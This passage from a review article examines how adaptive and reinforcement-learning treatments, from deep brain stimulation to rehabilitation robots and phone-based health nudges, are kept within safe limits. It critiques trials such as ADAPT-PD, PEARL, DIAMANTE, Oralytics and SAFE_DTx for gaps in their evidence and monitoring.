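where $\mu$ is the best estimate of its safety, $\sigma$ the standard deviation, and values below 0 are unsafe. With $\beta=1$, a setting can pass when the best estimate is a full standard deviation on the unsafe side. If the model is right, the chance that such a setting is safe is only 16 per cent. Wei and colleagues chose this optimistic rule because the cautious one hardly explores at all when there are hundreds of variables.

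In a test on artificial functions, 81 per cent of the method's choices were safe, compared with 77 or 78 per cent for rival methods. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they used clinical knowledge to restrict the options for the patient, which is probably the main reason the patient stayed safe. They also acknowledge that the method could make more unsafe choices on an unexplored problem.

| System | Source of the limit | Patients | Main result |
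|---|---|---|---|
| Sarikhani and colleagues | clinician's maximum, or a boundary found by the algorithm | 15 | tremor control similar to clinical settings |
| Gao and colleagues | clinical strength as ceiling; a floor for random data collection | 4 | 20–55% less energy, no clear loss of benefit |
| Wei and colleagues | clinically chosen region and a learned safety model | 1 | better control of 7 of 8 muscles, 3 unsafe configurations |

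The results from these 20 patients show that learning within limits is feasible under supervision. None of the three studies ran the same learner in patients without a limit, which would have been hard to justify, so they could not measure how much harm the limits prevented.

### What a short session misses

A session can reveal only the effects that appear during it. If a stimulation strength causes a side effect about once an hour on average, a 100-second test has a 97 per cent chance of missing it, and a full hour still has a 37 per cent chance. One patient in Negi and colleagues' study passed the initial test at 60 pulses a second but developed worse symptoms and intense discomfort with longer exposure. Negi and colleagues still count that patient among the six who tolerated the adaptive treatment.

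Slow side effects also make it awkward to count risk per decision. Gao and colleagues' agent makes 600 decisions in a 20-minute session. At a risk of 0.001 per decision, the harm bound for one session would exceed 60 per cent. For a device that acts every few seconds, it makes more sense to measure the risk per day at each strength while the patient goes about her normal life.

Medication is a harder problem because it moves both limits. A hypothetical patient might need at least 2.5 mA off medication and tolerate up to 3.5 mA. On medication, she needs only 1.5 mA and tolerates no more than 2.8 mA. The ADAPT-PD rule would start her with a range of 1.5 to 3.5 mA. This works if the device always detects her medication state correctly. If it doesn't, it could give her 3.5 mA when she tolerates only 2.8, or 1.5 mA when she needs 2.5. The range that suits her in both states is 2.5 to 2.8 mA, which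 leaves very little room to adapt.

Busch and colleagues saw both kinds of error. When they set the limits with patients on medication, the lower limit was too low in four of eight. They advise testing the lower limit off medication in such cases, and also testing the upper limit on medication when the device might misread the patient's state. The safe set then starts narrow, and clinicians can gradually return to the wider limits once the device follows the patient's state reliably.

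Walking or dyskinesia can produce electrical artefacts that look like high beta activity. The device then raises the current, which can cause more dyskinesia and more artefacts. Dyskinetic periods occurred in four of the eight Berlin patients even though the current seemed to be adapting properly. When walking produced such artefacts in one patient, the team lowered the upper limit, took the signal from the less affected side of the brain, and delayed the device's response by 3.6 seconds.

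Faulty thresholds can also leave the current stuck at its upper or lower limit. At the first follow-up visit, this had happened in 6 of 16 brain hemispheres. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge found that learning algorithms tend to move to the edges of the permitted range, but a single-threshold device moves there by design. Each limit should therefore be a strength that the patient could tolerate all day, not just for a few minutes, in either medication state.

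Limits also go out of date. When Wilkins and colleagues repeated their calibration about three months later, some ranges had shifted considerably. On the left side of one patient's brain, the range went from 3.4–4.3 mA to 4.2–5.0 mA, so the two hardly overlapped. In another patient, the range on one side fell from 2.2–2.8 mA to 1.2–2.4 mA, although the electrode contacts were the same both times. The old maximum was 0.4 mA above the new one. The disease may have changed, or the measurements may be noisy. In either case, a device still using the first range would have had the wrong limits.

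Over several years, the disease reduces the benefit of stimulation. HealthDay's *Subthalamic deep brain stimulation effective long term for Parkinson disease* (2025) reports on 137 patients whose movement scores without medication had improved by 51 per cent after one year but by 36 per cent after five. A minimum stimulation strength that gives acceptable relief in the first year may therefore be too weak in the fifth.

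More visits can catch many of these problems, but they take a lot of time. Busch and colleagues needed an average of 7.8 programming visits per patient, and one patient gave up because the visits seemed too much trouble for the likely benefit. Louie and colleagues needed an average of 6.4 visits of about five hours each, or 32 hours per patient, to optimise the settings.

ADAPT-PD also let patients pause the adaptive mode between visits if they felt it wasn't working well, and return to their earlier constant setting. This fallback doesn't depend on the brain signal being right, but it works only for harms that patients can feel and have time to act on. They may not notice that their speech has become less clear, and a fall happens too quickly for them to change the setting.

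## Rehabilitation and digital health trials

Rehabilitation clinics measure what a patient can do, much as stimulation clinics measure which currents a patient tolerates, but they mostly use the result to decide how hard an exercise should be. The assessment sets a target difficulty as well as a limit, because an exercise that is slightly too hard usually frustrates the patient rather than injuring her, and one that is too easy wastes the session.

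### Difficulty levels built from an assessment

Metzger, Lambercy and colleagues (2014), in *Assessment-driven selection and adaptation of exercise difficulty in robot-assisted therapy*, tested this approach for four weeks in six people who had recently had a stroke. Their robot holds the thumb and fingers and can open the hand or turn the forearm. Before therapy began, the robot measured how far patients could turn their forearm and the smallest differences in finger opening and stiffness they could feel.

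These measurements set the spacing of the difficulty levels. In one exercise, the robot moves the patient's fingers to one of several openings, and she has to say which one without seeing her hand. If the smallest difference she can feel (her threshold) is 4.25 mm, level 1 has three openings 8.5 mm apart, twice her threshold. Level 2 has four openings 6.8 mm apart, or 1.6 times her threshold. A patient with a threshold of 2 mm would start with openings 4 mm apart.

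A rule then changes the level between sessions. The patient moves up a level if her success rate is 70 per cent or more, moves down a level if it is 20 per cent or less, and otherwise stays at the same level. The robot adapts to her performance but does not learn, because the rule never changes.

Patients succeeded in 62 per cent of their first attempts on average and in 64 per cent over the whole programme, fairly close to the target of 70 per cent. However, two memory exercises were too hard, and most patients averaged below 47 per cent on them. The rule couldn't correct this, because a patient who succeeds 40 per cent of the time is still well above the cut-off for an easier level. The assessment wasn't always reliable either. Four of the sensory tests reached their 20-minute time limit before finding a threshold, so the procedure used the last difference tried as the threshold.

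Other safeguards protected the patients against injury: mechanical stops, software limits on movement and force, and a physiotherapist who watched for pain and overstretching. All six patients completed the programme, but the study didn't test whether the assessment prevented any harm.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical efficacy and cortical network modulation*, ran a randomised trial of an arm robot in 38 stroke patients. They used the Fugl-Meyer score, a standard measure of arm movement with a maximum of 66, to set how much the robot helped:

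| Baseline score | Robot's help | Movements |
|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | high | simple, at a single joint or reaching from the shoulder |
| 31–45 | moderate | reaching with several joints |
| 46 or more | minimal, or resistance | reaching and handling in several directions |

Therapists reduced the help as patients improved, following criteria written in advance. They stopped a session if pain exceeded 4 out of 10, blood pressure exceeded 180/110, or the patient felt dizzy. This system also follows rules rather than learning.

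The table has no row for scores below 18, but the median baseline score in the robot group was 11. The published rule therefore gave no settings for at least 10 of the group's 19 patients, and their therapists must have chosen them in some other way. The score may also be too crude for choosing settings. Metzger and colleagues' patients had similar Fugl-Meyer scores, from 52 to 61, but differed substantially in what they could feel.

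After two weeks, the robot group had gained a median of 9 points and the control group 6, although both had the same amount of therapy. The difference was statistically significant, but the robot group started lower and still had a lower median at the end, 19 compared with 28. The trial could not show whether the bands themselves helped, because occupational therapy used the same three bands in both groups.

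### A list of permitted changes for incontinence

Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence*, describe an app that uses reinforcement learning to plan pelvic floor exercises, drinking times and intervals between toilet visits for men who leak urine after prostate cancer surgery. The agent estimated the long-term value of each option from the bladder diaries and behaviour records of earlier patients.

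The agent chooses from a fixed list of "clinically admissible" changes, of which the paper gives only examples. A man who trains reliably but still leaks might get 15 more minutes of pelvic floor training at the same intensity. If he then completes fewer sessions, the app might cut the extra time to 5 minutes. Preset ranges limit the size of every change, and the reward includes a penalty for approaching a safety threshold.

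The paper doesn't identify who approved the list. The patients' needs were drawn from a literature review and two rounds of expert meetings. Clinicians can add limits for an individual patient, such as a contraindication, so the allowed actions are close to a safe set based on a baseline assessment. Clinicians also help approve each plan, and the app sends them a recommendation to review when the model's output is uncertain or the patient has complex conditions. In the pilot, 3 of 16 cases went to a clinician for this review.

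It is unclear how much the agent explored. Fan and colleagues write that it learns without exploration in patients, but they also describe it exploring by occasionally trying an option other than the one it rates highest.

The 16 men used the app for three months. Median leaks fell from 7 to 4 a day, and urine lost in a one-hour test fell from 8.5 to 3.5 grams. There was no control group, and 11 of the men had had their operation only one to three months earlier. According to the paper, the problem usually lasts 3 to 12 months, so many of the men would probably have improved without the app.

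Some of the statistics are also wrong. With 16 patients, the test the paper describes for these outcomes can't produce a z-value above 4, but the paper reports 5.56 for both. The improvement may still be statistically significant. The pilot shows that an app with such limits is workable, but the paper doesn't report how often the limits blocked a change, so it doesn't show whether they protected anyone.

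### Menus that are low-risk for everyone

In several larger trials, the agent only chooses which messages to send to people's phones, or when to send them. These options carry little risk for anyone, so the trials do not need a separate safe set for each patient.

*A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2025) tested nudges to walk more. *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024) reports DIAMANTE, a similar trial for people with diabetes and symptoms of depression. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm in an Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues) describes Oralytics, which encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth.

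| Trial | People | Agent's options | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEARL | 13,463 randomised, 7,711 analysed | 155 nudges, and when to send them | no nudges, random nudges, or nudges based on a survey | 296 more steps a day than with no nudges after one month |
| DIAMANTE | 168 analysed | types of message, including none, and time of day | random messages, or only a weekly question about mood | steps up 19% over 24 weeks, against 1.6% and 3.9% |
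| Oralytics | 79 | prompt or no prompt, twice a day for 70 days | none | some evidence of learning when prompts help |

PEARL gives the best evidence that learning can help within a fixed menu, because three of its four groups received nudges from the same bank. After one month, the group with the learning agent walked 218 more steps a day than the group with random nudges, and 238 more than the group whose nudges depended on a survey about barriers to exercise. By subtraction, random nudges added only about 80 steps a day compared with no nudges, and survey-based nudges about 60. Tailoring nudges to an initial survey therefore did no better in this trial than choosing them at random. The benefit of learning was modest compared with the roughly 5,600 steps a day that people walked at the start. After two months, the group with the agent was still 210 steps a day ahead of the group with no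 nudges.

DIAMANTE's 19 per cent increase is weaker evidence, although it looks more impressive. According to the statistical model, the group with the learning agent started at about 3,200 steps and finished at about 3,800. The group with random messages went from 3,700 to 3,760, so the two groups finished almost level. The difference in starting levels wasn't statistically significant, but some of the gain could be a return to normal after a low start.

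An agent that learns which action to choose doesn't always improve outcomes, even when all the available actions are harmless. In *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*, Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues (2025) randomised 1,121 adults to personalised messages, random messages or mood monitoring alone. Depression symptoms fell by 25 per cent across the groups, with no significant difference between them.

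The Oralytics trial had no comparison group, and Trella and colleagues leave its effect on brushing to a separate analysis. They tested whether the agent had learned anything by simulating the trial 500 times with prompts that had no effect in a given state, then comparing the results with what the real agent had learned. The agent had apparently learned that evening prompts help people who brush badly, have had few prompts and haven't opened the app, and that morning prompts don't help people who already brush well and use the app. It also seemed to have learned that prompts help in a third state, but that pattern was probably due to chance.

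### What the trials monitored

DIAMANTE applied a simple baseline assessment to the whole trial, excluding people who were pregnant or unable to walk. Researchers then mainly monitored whether step data were arriving. The system sent a reminder when data stopped, and staff telephoned if the gap lasted more than three days. Participants could reply "STOP" to end the messages. The DIAMANTE paper reports no results on adverse events, and PEARL's abstract gives step counts but no safety outcomes.

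Oralytics had a more detailed system for detecting software failures. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*, describe it alongside the system for MiWaves, an app that aims to reduce cannabis use in young adults. They sort problems into three levels:

- *Red* problems affect participants or the scientific value of the data, for example when someone gets far too many prompts.
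- *Yellow* problems prevent the agent from learning or choosing properly.
- *Green* problems need only a written record so that analysts can allow for them later.

The Oralytics trial had 15 incidents that triggered a fallback. The learning service was down on four days, affecting 23 or 24 people each time, and their phones used the last prompt schedule they had stored. When the service couldn't build a schedule, it sent prompts with 50% probability. A separate engineering fault made the data from 7 of the 79 participants unusable.

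A random choice is an acceptable fallback only because both options are harmless. If Mrs Adler's agent failed, the clinic could not safely pick one of the ten exercise levels at random. It would need a fallback action that is safe for her, stored where a software failure can't affect it.

Another failure in MiWaves would have been much worse with individual safe sets. On the first day, staff removed some fraudulent participants without informing the learning software. The two lists of participants no longer matched, and one person received the choice intended for another. This hardly matters when both options are harmless, but the same mistake in a cardiac clinic could give Mrs Adler the safe set of a much fitter patient. She could then be offered level 9 even if her exercise test was right and the mask worked. Errors like this count towards $e$, the share of patients with a wrong safe set,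 as do errors in the assessment itself.

Early in the Oralytics trial, staff noticed that very few participants had any prompts scheduled. The agent had chosen correctly, but another part of the system had sent blank schedules to some phones. A monitor that checks only the agent's decisions would miss this fault, so monitoring must also cover what reaches the patient.

### The missing comparison

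A low rate of harm in these trials would be weak evidence that limits chosen for each patient work. If every option is safe for everyone, no assessment can allow an unsafe one, so $e$ is zero however poor the assessment is. Even a trial as large as PEARL can't show whether a clinic is good at deciding who may use a risky option.

A uniform menu also works much less well for stronger treatments, because it can contain only what is safe for the most vulnerable patient. If one person in Mrs Adler's programme can manage only levels 1 and 2, everyone has to stay at those levels, and the restriction gap is large for most of them. Messages avoid this problem because few people need a risky one.

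The most useful trial would compare two groups using the same agent, one with a narrower safe set and one with a wider set, after clinicians had judged both sets acceptable. Mrs Adler's clinic could compare its ten-beat margin with a five-beat margin. Her ischaemia appears at 118 beats a minute, so the five-beat margin would add level 7, which has a target of 112, to her safe set. If patients with the five-beat margin did better without more harm, the ten-beat margin would be too cautious.

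Each group would need its own copy of the agent, because if one agent pooled data from both, results from patients with wider sets would influence treatment in the narrower group. The clinic could also randomise patients within each group to a learning agent or to random choices from the same set. This would separate the effect of the limit from the effect of learning, and show whether the amount of harm depends on how the agent chooses.

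A trial of this form is practical. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes a plan for the ADAPT trial to enrol 150 cardiac rehabilitation patients and assign them to four groups in a similar way. The groups will differ in whether patients get personalisation by reinforcement learning and whether they get a separate component on motivation, but not in the range of options.

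Such a trial would need a common harm as its main safety outcome, such as having to stop a session early because of symptoms. If this happened to 20 per cent of patients with the narrower set and 30 per cent with the wider one, about 290 patients per group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Dangerous heart rhythms are too rare to compare in a trial of that size.

### The SAFE_DTx proposal

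*SAFE_DTx* (Rim, 2026) proposes a general design for digital therapeutics, software that delivers treatment. One module predicts the patient's short-term response to each option, such as whether she will complete a session, and estimates how certain that prediction is. A second module removes every option that breaks rules set by medical experts and chooses the best of the rest. If the prediction is too uncertain, the software uses a low-risk fallback and alerts a clinician. If the patient reports suicidal thoughts, the only action the software may take is to call for human help.

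As with an action mask, clinicians can check the rules without understanding the prediction model. But the framework has had only one test, on 100 simulated patients with depression over 56 days:

| Strategy | Sessions completed | Completion rate | Unsafe days |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE_DTx | 1,146 | 88.8% | 0% |
| Greedy, no safety rules | 2,098 | 41.1% | 51.7% |
| Fixed schedule | 2,034 | 72.6% | 21.9% |

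In Rim's table, SAFE_DTx patients completed about 11 sessions each, compared with 20 on the fixed schedule, yet Rim concludes that SAFE_DTx achieved the greatest total engagement. Its completion rate was high because the software apparently offered far fewer sessions, about 1,290 compared with 2,800. Rim also describes the fixed schedule as having no explicit safety incidents, although the table lists 1,227 unsafe days for it.

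The comparison can't isolate the effect of the safety rules either, because the greedy strategy lacks the rules, ignores the patient's current state and pursues a different goal. Running SAFE_DTx with and without its rules would be a fairer test. Rim presents the simulation as an illustration, not as clinical evidence. Rim recommends testing the system on historical data, then with clinicians reviewing its recommendations, before a randomised trial.

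### Harms that a list of safe actions can miss

A message that is harmless by itself can become a burden when it arrives every day. In DIAMANTE, random selection sent no motivational message 24 per cent of the time, while the learning agent sent none only 9 per cent of the time. Including feedback messages, the agent's patients would have received about 310 messages over 24 weeks, compared with about 260 under random selection. The agent's goal was to increase steps, which gave it little basis for withholding messages unless they reduced walking.

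Oralytics kept the probability of a prompt between 0.2 and 0.8 so that researchers could analyse the results afterwards. Someone who found the prompts useless could therefore still expect at least 28 in 140 decisions. A weekly cap on messages would address this better than a list of approved messages. Once the patient reached the cap, the only permitted action would be to send nothing.

The wording of a message can matter too. One of DIAMANTE's example messages, "Yesterday, you did not reach your goal", could discourage someone with depression. The paper reports the messages' effect on steps but not on mood.

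Too little treatment is harder to notice than too much because nothing visibly goes wrong. The incontinence app's reward depends largely on whether patients complete their exercises. Suppose a man completes 95 per cent of his sessions when they last 15 minutes and 75 per cent when they last 30. An agent rewarded only for completion chooses the short sessions, even though the long ones would give him an average of 22.5 minutes of training per planned session instead of about 14. Both lengths are safe, so the action mask permits the short sessions. The remedy is to set a minimum dose, like the lower limit of a stimulation window.

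*Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) discusses a related problem in an app that helps people with high blood pressure eat less salt. The agent can send a notification when a user arrives at a restaurant or grocery store, and its reward is whether she opens the app within 30 minutes. Once she has learned to choose low-salt food, she may no longer need to open the app. The agent may then send too few reminders, even if they would help her keep the habit. Gonzalez and colleagues accept this risk because too many notifications are a burden and people start to ignore them.

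Patients may also stop using the treatment altogether. PEARL's main analysis left out 43 per cent of the people randomised, and DIAMANTE's included only people with at least 28 days of step data. People who leave because the messages annoy them can therefore be missing from the results instead of being counted as failures.

An agent can make the same mistake while it learns. Suppose that with frequent messages, 60 of 100 people walk 500 more steps a day, while the other 40 delete the app and gain nothing. With fewer messages, 95 people stay and gain 400 steps each. An agent that learns only from those who stay will choose frequent messages, although the average gain across all 100 people is 300 steps with frequent messages and 380 with fewer. Its reward therefore has to include the people who leave, for example by recording their gain as zero unless a follow-up call finds otherwise.
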